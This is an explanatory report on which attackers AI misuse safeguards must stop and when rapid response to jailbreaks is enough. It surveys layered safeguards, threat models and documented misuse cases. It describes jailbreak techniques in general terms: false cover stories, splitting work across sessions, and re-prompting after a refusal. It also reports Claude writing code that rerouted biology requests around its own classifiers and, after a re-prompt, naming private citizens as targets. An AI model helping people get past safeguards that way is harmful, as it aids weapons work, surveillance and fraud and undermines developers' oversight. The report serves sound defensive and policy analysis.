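# Which attackers AI misuse safeguards must stop, and when rapid response to jailbreaks is enough

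## What are jailbreaks, threat models and rapid response?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from huge amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm, such as by writing malicious software or working with dangerous pathogens. Developers therefore add misuse safeguards, which are measures that stop or discourage harmful use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the developer meant it to refuse.

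A developer can try to build safeguards that stop every jailbreak. Or it can accept that some jailbreaks will work, watch for them in use, and quickly update the safeguards to block each kind. This second approach is called rapid response. It always leaves a gap between the first harmful use of a jailbreak and the update that blocks it. How much that gap matters depends on who is attacking, how long they keep trying, and how much damage they can do before the update.

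*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, sorts jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak obtains something that the safeguards block only out of caution and that is very unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, which may be harmful. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests with a single method. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a method that turns any question, automatically or with trivial effort, into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. A method that unlocks many topics but yields vague or degraded answers would not count.

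The distinction matters because most large-scale harm takes many steps. Someone with a narrow jailbreak gets help with one step and then has to find another jailbreak for the next, so Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity. However, in a later post on grading jailbreaks, Anthropic says it may raise a rating when one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in very widely used software.

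### The safeguards a request meets

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with a full set of safeguards, which they chose because they expected leading AI companies to use similar ones. These safeguards apply to a request in a fairly natural order, and each has access to different information.

The earliest check comes at sign-up, when an AI developer can demand proof of identity, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for this check. Its title refers to dual use, the term for knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and most safety systems guess at the difference from the question's wording, which anyone can make up. An affiliation with a hospital or university is harder to fake. But an identity check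 doesn't show what the person will later ask. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that people can fabricate credentials and change employers, and that trusted organisations have insiders with bad intentions.

The next safeguard is the input classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects each request and blocks those it judges harmful. Developers can build one by giving a general language model instructions or by training a model specially for the job. A variant called the linear probe takes less computation and reads the main model's internal activity instead of the text, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). An input classifier works from the request, so it can't check whether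 the user's stated purpose is real. For example, a security professional hired by a company to break into its own systems asks for much the same help as a criminal would. Anthropic puts such requests in a "high-risk dual use" category and, for its Fable 5 model, aims to block them for everybody until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate. It also sets a "safety margin" by having the classifiers block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

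A request that passes the input classifier reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, developers show the model examples of good refusals, or reward answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. The model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to refuse. But this kind of training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so a jailbreak can still reach the dangerous knowledge. Developers can train against each new trick, but if they overdo it the model starts to decline ordinary medical questions too. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it where the developer can't monitor or patch it. Refusal training is the only one of these layers that remains in a downloaded model, and further training can undo it with surprisingly few examples.

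The output classifier checks the answer together with the request, so it can catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question. Some versions stop the reply while the model is still writing it. But the classifier has no information about what the reader already has or will combine the answer with. Both kinds of classifier also do worse when a harmful purpose shows only across many exchanges or several accounts, because each exchange may look fine by itself. Not every service has a real-time output classifier. Checking every answer costs money and slows the reply.

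Later monitoring covers some of this blind spot. Staff and automated tools search stored conversations for patterns, such as a user whose questions grow steadily more specific over an afternoon, and can also find what the classifiers have missed. But this happens after the user has received the answer. Human review is also slow and hard to scale, storing conversations raises privacy problems, and an honest safety researcher can look a lot like an attacker.

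The account ban comes last. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps making suspicious requests is first suspended temporarily, then warned, then banned. In egregious cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. A banned user can open another account, so how well a ban works depends on how hard the initial identity check makes that.

Real systems follow the same general plan. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 with refusal training, real-time classifiers and account-level enforcement, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring for Fable 5.

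Rapid response is a maintenance safeguard, meaning a measure that keeps other safeguards effective over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes maintenance safeguards from system safeguards, which stop someone with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, and access safeguards, which keep attackers from reaching the model. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with two maintenance safeguards. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and even buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price drops to what an amateur attacker might spend. It also adds every jailbreak it discovers to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, a set of requirements for its more dangerous models, likewise includes "rapid remediation", although the Future of Life Institute objects that the standard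 describes outcomes without measurable procedures for reaching them.

### Threat models

How strong each of these layers is depends on the attacker. A ban that ends a teenager's experiment is a minor expense for a criminal group with spare accounts. Judging whether safeguards are good enough therefore requires a threat model, which is a stated set of assumptions about the attacker, their resources, their route to harm and the size of that harm.

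Published threat models vary widely in detail. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, assumes an attacker who submits publicly circulating jailbreaks and does not adapt to the detector. It describes adaptive attackers as a harder case and excludes them. This is a reasonable starting point, but it specifies little beyond the attacker's method. Clymer and colleagues are much more specific. They assume a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count only cases where the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm as misuse attempts. Even very good results against public jailbreaks may therefore reveal little about how well a detector would work against such a novice.

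A usable threat model has to cover who the attackers are, their expertise in the field, their prompting skill, their money and time, how many accounts they can get, how they would cause harm, and how large that harm would be.

Expertise in the field and skill at prompting are easy to confuse, but an attacker can have either without the other. Expertise in the field means knowing about a subject such as viruses or network intrusion. Skill at prompting means knowing how to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Anthropic scores the two separately when it grades a jailbreak. It asks whether the output would help experts or only novices, and how much experience with language models someone needs to reproduce the method.

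The route to harm matters because of uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools. Uplift can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that did the same today would rate zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

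The table below scores seven types of attacker on these parts. The novice's budget and minimum effort come from Clymer and colleagues' definitions. The other scores are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Attacker | Expertise in the field | Skill at prompting | Money and time | Accounts | Route to harm | Size of harm | Discloses findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | None | Low; copies a known jailbreak | No money, a few minutes | One | Forbidden answers, out of curiosity or for petty ends | Very small | Has nothing new to disclose |
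| Hobbyist who publishes jailbreaks | Low | High | Little money, many evenings | A few | Indirect: other people copy the method | Small directly, larger through copying | Yes, to everyone at once |
| Paid researcher | Medium to high | High | A salary or bounty, weeks to months | As many as the work needs | None intended | None intended | Yes, normally to the developer first |
| Novice with harmful intent | Little or none | Low to medium | Under $30,000, more than two weeks | One or a few | The model supplies missing knowledge | Small chance of very large harm | No |
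| Criminal | Medium | Medium | Whatever the expected profit justifies | Many | Fraud, theft, extortion | Moderate per victim, large in sum | No; may sell the method |
| Professional scientist with harmful intent | High | Low to medium | Months, with a laboratory at hand | One, in a genuine name | The model speeds up work the person largely understands | Potentially very large | No |
| State-linked team | High | High | Large budget, years | Many, under false identities | Espionage or sabotage, with the model saving labour | Very large | No |

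The hobbyist means no great harm and, by publishing a jailbreak, shows the developer exactly what to fix. But everyone else can see it too. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who are not misusers themselves may find and share jailbreaks, including universal ones, which novices with harmful intent then use. Until the developer blocks a published jailbreak, the novice's low score for prompting hardly matters, because someone else has already found a prompt that works.

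Developers have written much more about the less skilled attackers than about the state-linked team. The Frontier Model Forum found that, for cybersecurity, companies' risk frameworks mostly focus on whether a model makes attacks easier for people with little skill. Amazon's refers to a "moderately skilled" person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of attacks. The frameworks generally set no threshold for highly skilled and well-funded groups, which may gain less from AI tools at first but could do the most damage with them.

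### Static robustness and rapid response

Suppose that on a Monday someone discovers a wording that gets a chatbot to write convincing scam messages in the name of a bank. Static robustness means that safeguards are supposed to withstand all jailbreaks from the day of release, without later patches. If the wording works, that defence has failed and there is no next step. Under rapid response, the developer expects some jailbreaks to work. Monitoring detects the unusual conversations on Tuesday, and by Wednesday an updated input classifier blocks the wording and, with luck, its close variants.

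The exposure window, the time from the first harmful use of a jailbreak until the block, was two days. How much harm this allows depends on the user. A casual user who had seen the trick online finds that it no longer works and gives up. A persistent misuser, someone with a harmful goal who changes method when blocked, has two days' worth of scam messages and looks for another wording. If Monday's answer had instead given someone the one missing step in making a weapon, that person would still have it after Wednesday's update.

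Detecting new jailbreaks is the fragile step in rapid response. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a working rapid response system at Sangfor, a security company, which updates its safeguards when new jailbreak techniques surface. New techniques vary too much for software to detect reliably, so a human team confirms each one before the software generates new training data.

The main argument for accepting an exposure window is that attempts to make models robust to jailbreaks in advance have a poor record. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, and that a decade of research on the same problem in image recognition had brought little progress. The record has improved somewhat since. The Frontier Model Forum says one set of Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands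 of hours of attempts to find universal jailbreaks by a red team, a group engaged to attack a system safely and expose its weaknesses. Still, Anthropic itself wrote in 2026 that full robustness is probably impossible for any model. In practice, developers therefore combine the two approaches, making jailbreaks hard to find and patching those that people find anyway.

Peng and colleagues showed that quick patching could work in principle. After seeing one example of each familiar kind of jailbreak, their best method cut the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer, more than 240-fold on those kinds. They noted that a developer can get better at spotting jailbreaks, for instance by paying for reports, and can speed up its updates, but has much less influence over the threat model. If one malicious answer can directly cause great harm, relying on rapid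 response alone may be inadequate. If an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, the developer has time to step in. It would also help if people tended to try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous, because the trivial attempt would reveal the method to the developer.

These questions are about how people behave, so a benchmark cannot settle them. The tests used six automated attack strategies on a standard list of harmful requests. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues therefore left open whether rapid response is enough. They said the answer depends on the threat model, and that understanding the threat model would take further research into how misuse actually happens.

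## Who misuses language models, how, and what do the records leave out?

Since Peng and colleagues called for such research, AI companies have published long descriptions of accounts they banned, and a Cambridge researcher has interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, about their use of chatbots. These sources, along with older studies of the people who write jailbreaks, give a fair idea of how several kinds of attacker work, but not of how common each kind is. They also suggest that jailbreaks, at least the sort people post online, play a smaller part in serious misuse than one might expect.

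### Hobbyists and the people who copy them

The early evidence is mostly about hobbyists. For *Do Anything Now* (2024), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 28 accounts whose owners kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. When they tested the prompts, the best ones obtained forbidden answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, in about 95% of attempts, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. A casual user in 2023 therefore needed little skill beyond using a search engine to jailbreak these models. OpenAI also seems to have been slow to patch them, since its staff could have read the same websites.

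*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who attack language models for work or pleasure. They talked about curiosity, fun and worry over what the models might do, and the paper's definition of the activity excludes malice. These interviewees fit the hobbyist in the table above fairly well. But a fraudster is unlikely to volunteer for a research interview, and neither study followed the people who copied the prompts, so the studies can't show how many of those people gave up after a refusal or how many wanted something harmful.

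Extremists share methods too, as hobbyists do. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek article that relays reporting by Al Jazeera, describes a technical forum for supporters of Islamic State. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists' use of the internet, got into the forum and found members advising each other on how to use AI and get past its safeguards. Everyone who picks up a jailbreak there has at least declared sympathy with a violent cause.

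### Scientists and weapons engineers

The most detailed public record of serious misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company interrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from dating scams to state espionage. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical misuse. The National (2026) dates the report to 10 September and relays the company's claim that it disrupted every operation mentioned, though the disruption took quite different forms and went further in some cases than in others.

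In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, which can help with vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic describes no jailbreak, and the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application.

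However, investigators traced the request to an online platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers disguised where the traffic came from and used an arrangement under which nobody keeps the conversations. They also set up the platform to send a request to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse it.

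Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform again, using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that steered biology requests away from Claude, because the operator had described this as a fix for excessive refusals. It also helped to edit the chikungunya team's research materials, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. The classifier held, and a quick patch would have made little difference because there was no jailbreak to fix.

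A researcher working on highly pathogenic bird flu got further with Claude itself. These viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread efficiently from person to person, so any work on how they adapt to mammals is sensitive. Over several weeks the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments, analysing data and editing text. Anthropic reports that the researcher disguised their location and used an anonymous email address, but it reports no jailbreak. Its classifiers blocked this kind of work on stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5.

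Anthropic estimates that the uplift was mostly clerical. That is plausible for those models, though a company in its position would also prefer that estimate. The classifiers kept the researcher away from the most capable models, but thousands of messages about a possible pandemic virus went through before the ban. Anthropic doesn't mention the researcher returning, but it may have failed to recognise a return.

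A group of missile engineers in northern Yemen relied more on deception. They ran three programmes, including one for a guided rocket and one for a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and they used Claude in place of human software engineers. They hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude to help work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic then banned the accounts it could link to the group, but the engineers had already built simulation tools that run without Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how long the operation lasted or whether the group returned.

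The classifiers let most of the work through in three further biology cases. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, and their stated aims were largely medical. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and an expert working on new compounds falls outside that purpose.

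All five biology cases involve working scientists, and the weapons developers already had hardware and knew how to use it. None of them resembles the novice that Clymer and colleagues assume. Such novices may be rare, they may give up early when a model refuses to help, or their clumsy attempts may not have seemed notable enough to publish. The case studies can't show which explanation is right, though the answer matters a great deal for deciding which safeguards are worthwhile.

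### Spies, criminals and a lone hacktivist

Computer attacks are better documented. Fortune (2025) reported that in mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out attacks and not just for advice. Anthropic wrote that November that the operators had jailbroken Claude by telling it that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and by giving it the attack in small, innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic mapped the operation over about ten days and banned accounts as it found them.

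By 2026 Anthropic was finding attackers with far fewer resources working the same way. A single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, entirely on stolen API keys (codes that let a program use somebody's paid AI service). The hacktivist tracked 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. A group whose operators included two undergraduates at a Chinese university targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. If so, the gap between the criminal and the state-linked team in the table above may matter less for cyber attacks than it used to.

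Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them (about 560) had used AI to write malicious software. Malware may be easier to detect than, say, a well-written letter to a victim's bank, so this figure may overstate malware's share of all cyber misuse.

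Other companies described more modest efforts by attackers in 2025. In January, Google's threat analysts reported that hostile groups had tried publicly available jailbreaks on its Gemini models, with little effort and no success. By November, they were describing users who claimed to be students or players in a hacking competition, at least one of whom got help that Gemini had first refused. AI has mainly increased how much one person can do in a day. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up methods they already had, and Anthropic similarly said that none of its 2026 cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique.

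### Boko Haram's AI units

Company reports start from a user account, but Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed the users themselves. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks, repair weapons, improve explosives and afterwards review what had gone wrong.

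By these accounts, foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use chatbots, including how to jailbreak them. One session had 30 to 50 participants. Both factions then set up AI units. Fighters sent their questions to the units, whose members asked a chatbot and sent back the answers. The units also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several services. When a chatbot refused, they reworked the request or asked the foreign trainers for help, and when an account became unusable, they moved to another. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* adds that members disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects.

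Organisations complicate the threat models described earlier because they can combine one person's knowledge of weapons with another's skill at jailbreaks and a third person's credit card. A safeguard that relies on each attacker lacking at least one of these will do badly against such a group.

Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence, and that many of its central claims rest on what defectors said. Juelich acknowledges this and says the study can't determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities. One former commander said AI had told them which chemicals would make an explosion heavier. He may well be right, but the jihadist networks that now teach prompting have long spread knowledge of weapons too, so the chatbot wasn't the only possible source of better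 bombs.

The study mostly covers 2023 and 2024, though one former member could describe use in 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Safeguards have changed since then, so these accounts are not a test of current ones. Some of the requests were harmless by themselves, such as how to jump a motorcycle over a trench. Juelich replies that requests about explosives were not harmless and that the safeguards should have stopped them.

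Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI is mostly a "force multiplier" and less likely to produce new types of attack. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, go further and criticise the habit of assuming that each new technology will transform terrorism. Their caution seems reasonable about mass-casualty weapons, which interested some former Boko Haram members but which the group hasn't used AI to build. It is less reassuring about ordinary attacks, because an insurgency that has killed more than 35,000 people can do more harm without a new type of weapon.

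### How often did misuse need a jailbreak?

A lie about one's purpose can count as a jailbreak, and Anthropic used the word that way for GTG-1002. But a cover story that fits only one request is harder to catch with a classifier than a trick that works on many. A developer can collect examples of the trick and train a classifier on them, while a false story about a university project looks much like a true one and gives the classifier little to learn from.

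The table below compares the main cases on this point.

| Case | Jailbreak or cover story? | How long it lasted | What stopped it | Did the attacker come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya platform | No jailbreak reported; a cover story for the rerouting code | Weeks at least | A classifier for the application, bans for the accounts | Yes, within days |
| Bird flu researcher | No jailbreak reported; hidden identity | Several weeks | Classifiers on stronger models, then a ban | No return reported |
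| Missile engineers in Yemen | Cover stories and divided work | Not stated | Safeguards in part, then bans | No return reported |
| GTG-1002 | Cover story and divided work, which Anthropic called jailbreaking | About ten days after detection | Bans | No return reported |
| French-speaking hacktivist | No jailbreak reported | One month | Anthropic's intervention, details not stated | No return reported |
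| Boko Haram | Both, according to former members | 2023 to at least 2024 | Nothing for long | Yes, through other accounts |

In several of Anthropic's other cases, users didn't even need a cover story. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find intermediaries who would get European goods around trade controls, and each request was an ordinary business email or supplier search. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to the model looked like those of any role-play app. Claude refused explicit requests from two Iranian security units to profile people, but it helped with much of the software they used for surveillance.

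Asking again was sometimes enough to get past a refusal. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a report for suppressing unrest. The user prompted it again, and it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for what the security services call "control". Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases. The second prompt was technically a jailbreak, but it required no method that anyone would be likely to post online.

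In the clearest search for jailbreaks in Anthropic's report, an AI lab set out to extract Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden. The lab wanted to copy Claude's abilities by training its own model on that reasoning. It sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a much larger operation. Jailbreak researchers tend to imagine this kind of attacker, with plenty of money, technical skill and patience.

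Tests of chatbots also suggest that plain requests often work. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* describes how Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models. The prompts were single messages with no follow-up, drawn from a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what an ordinary web search easily finds. The share rose when testers said the same question was for research, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*. In a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, eight out of ten chatbots helped testers posing as teenagers plan violence, IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported. Neither test involved real attackers or shows that anyone could have carried out an attack with the answers. But both show that a casual user may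 get a harmful answer without having heard of jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks may matter more than these records suggest, because people have little reason to break a strong safeguard when a weaker model will do. The bird flu researcher and the chikungunya platform both turned to weaker or more permissive models. If those models become harder to misuse, or if attackers start to need abilities that only the best-protected models have, jailbreaks should become more common. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its heavily protected Fable and Mythos models. The safeguards may deter attackers, attackers may be content with other models for now, or the monitoring may have missed something.

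### What the records leave out

A company's threat report covers only the attackers it caught, and who gets caught depends on how the company looks for them. Anthropic found its 832 cyber accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Those methods would probably miss an attacker who uses a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers, asks a few questions and leaves. This is a serious problem for judging rapid response, which requires knowing about the misuse that goes undetected.

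Companies could estimate how much misuse they miss. Suppose testers secretly make 100 misuse attempts of a certain kind and the monitoring team catches 60. If the team also caught 300 real cases of that kind in the same period, there were probably about 500 in total. The estimate depends on the testers behaving like real attackers, which is hard to guarantee when they imitate state-linked teams and easier for common fraud. Companies could get a second estimate by reviewing a random sample of conversations, including those no classifier flagged. This would work poorly for very rare misuse, since even a large sample might contain none, and it raises privacy problems.

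The published cases are also a selection from those the company caught. Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones, so the casual user who tries one jailbreak and gives up is almost absent. It would help if companies published how many accounts they suspended for each kind of harm, how many used a recognisable jailbreak, how many stopped after their first refusal, and how many came back after a ban. They could also publish the time between the first harmful request and the block. Anthropic does not give this figure for the missile engineers, who seem to have been at work for some time, so nobody outside the company can calculate the exposure window.

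Another problem is that companies report on themselves. Anthropic has reasons to look vigilant, and reports of foreign spies also support its political arguments about access to American AI. These motives don't make the cases false, and some have outside support. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence, tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about one in Kenya. Anthropic also publishes failures, including the return of the chikungunya operator. But outsiders can't check the biology cases. Anthropic withheld the names of scientists, institutions and countries, partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That seems fair to the scientists, and an independent auditor with access to the conversations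 could still check whether the published summaries are accurate without naming anyone in public.

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reviewed institutions that deal with terrorist use of AI and found that only the European Union's AI Office has real enforcement power. The office can, for example, compel developers to give access to their models, but it doesn't treat terrorism as a specific AI risk.

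Intent is the hardest thing to infer from a log. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most of them were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic says it doesn't claim that the scientists in its case studies intended harm. The scientists themselves might not know whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. More conversation data won't reveal intent in such cases. Verified information about users' institutions would help a little, and so would follow-up by governments or inspectors who can find out what a laboratory does.

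The records also tend to end when the user closes the chat. Anthropic learned of the failed rocket test because the engineers came back to ask about it. If the rocket had flown well, they might have had no reason to mention it. Not knowing outcomes makes uplift very hard to measure, and it may bias the record towards attackers whose plans go wrong. Police files, captured devices and victims' reports would help. Tech Against Terrorism's new tracker of public incidents lists more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence, with links to more than 70 deaths. A link to a death doesn't mean that the attack would have failed without AI. Attackers usually leave a search history, and investigators would have to compare what else is in it with what the chatbot provided to judge whether AI made the difference.

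An attacker who uses several services leaves each company with only part of the record. The chikungunya platform sent its most sensitive requests to a competitor's model, so Anthropic has a record of its own model's refusals, but any answers may be in the competitor's records. The dating company also divided its work among several providers. Companies already exchange some information about banned accounts. To reconstruct a whole operation, they would need to match conversations as well as accounts before routine deletion removes the records.

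The use of open-weight models is the largest gap in the records, because developers can't monitor it. Some traces appear in the records of hosted services. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a national surveillance system that then ran on local models, so banning the consultant had no effect on the finished system. A Chinese military researcher connected targeting software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic knows about both local models only because these people also used Claude. Someone who used only open-weight models would not appear in any company's threat report. Download figures for models stripped of their safety training would give a rough idea of interest, though most people who download them probably have no harmful plans. Captured computers would provide more evidence, because they can still hold the model and the conversations. Interviews like Juelich's would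 also help if researchers asked which models people ran themselves.

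## Which combinations of attacker and harm call for strong safeguards?

A developer has to choose its safeguards without knowing how many dangerous users the records miss. Making every safeguard as strict as possible is cautious but has drawbacks. A classifier that blocks nearly all dangerous requests also blocks many harmless ones, identity checks put off ordinary customers, and human reviewers have to be paid. The developer needs a way to decide which harms justify strict safeguards and which it can leave to rapid response.

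### A test for costly safeguards

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post by Anderljung and Hazell for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides misuse into stages. Someone gets a capability, causes harm with it, and then faces the consequences. With deepfake pornography, for example, a developer can stop its model from producing sexual images, a social network can take the images down, and a court can punish whoever made them.

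Measures at the first stage tend to hinder legitimate users the most. For example, a model that won't write anything about violence is of little use to a crime novelist. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer later measures where those work. They think restricting a capability is most justified when the harm is especially serious, when other measures aren't enough on their own, and when the restriction can spare most legitimate users.

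Their conditions barely cover the attacker, who matters just as much. To justify costly safeguards, a threat model should show that the harm is large, that someone is willing to cause it, that the model would help this person more than other tools would, and that no later barrier would stop the attack. A later barrier might be a bank's fraud checks or the difficulty of obtaining materials.

These conditions roughly multiply. The harm a model adds in a year is the number of people who try, times the increase in each person's chance of success, times the harm from one success. Later barriers reduce the chance of success. If a model raises the chance that each of 10,000 fraudsters steals $2,000 by 10 percentage points, it adds about $2 million in losses. If one person per decade tries to start an epidemic that would kill a million people, and the model raises that person's chance of success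 by one percentage point, it adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year. These invented numbers show why a rare attacker with a small uplift can matter more than thousands of common criminals. If any factor is zero, the model adds no harm and there is no case for the safeguard.

### Four pairs of attacker and harm

The table below applies the test to four pairs of attacker and harm. The entries are rough judgements, and the evidence for the two weapons cases comes later in the section.

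| Attacker and harm | Size of harm | Willing attackers | Uplift beyond other tools | Later barriers | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user, offensive text | Small | Very many | Almost none | Moderators on the sites where people post | Refusal training and occasional patches |
| Criminal, fraud | Moderate per victim, large in sum | Many | Mostly cheaper labour | Banks, platforms and police stop some of it | Monitoring, bans and rapid response |
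| Novice, known biological or chemical weapon | Very large | Very few | Modest in the one large trial, which used older models | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Strong safeguards from the day of release |
| Expert team, novel weapon or major cyberattack | Potentially the largest | Few, often with state backing | Probably substantial, but poorly measured | Weak, because the team has a laboratory or doesn't need one | Strong safeguards, identity checks and detection outside the model |

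Offensive text meets few of the criteria for strong safeguards. People can insult strangers without a chatbot, and a jailbreak that works for a week adds little to the offensive text already online.

The fake dating profiles in Anthropic's threat report show that attackers are willing to use AI for fraud. But the harm from fraud grows with the number of messages sent, so a developer that blocks a method after two days prevents most of the harm criminals would have done with it over a year. The developer can also tolerate safeguards that miss a few attempts, because no single scam is a catastrophe.

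A weapon is different because a few successful conversations might be enough to cause the harm. The hardest case to judge is a novice trying to make a known weapon. The harm would be enormous, but there may be hardly any such people, the model may not help them much, and they may fail in the laboratory whatever help they get.

An expert team probably has a laboratory, suppliers and a plausible reason to order materials, so the barriers that stop a novice don't stop the team. A cyberattack needs no materials. The team is also the most able to get round a safeguard. RAND (2026), a research organisation, therefore recommends different defences for different attackers. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with little money or expertise. A well-funded group or a state is more likely to be put off by higher costs or a higher chance of getting caught, so RAND wants companies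 and governments to pool warning signs. Activities that look harmless separately may form a clear pattern together.

### The attackers that developers name

Large developers set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help stronger attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

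OpenAI makes a similar division. Its "High" level covers a model that could help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Its "Critical" level covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could engineer a threat from start to finish without human involvement. Google DeepMind's critical capability level for these weapons refers to attackers with low to medium resources and harm on a severe scale, and depends less on whether the weapon is new.

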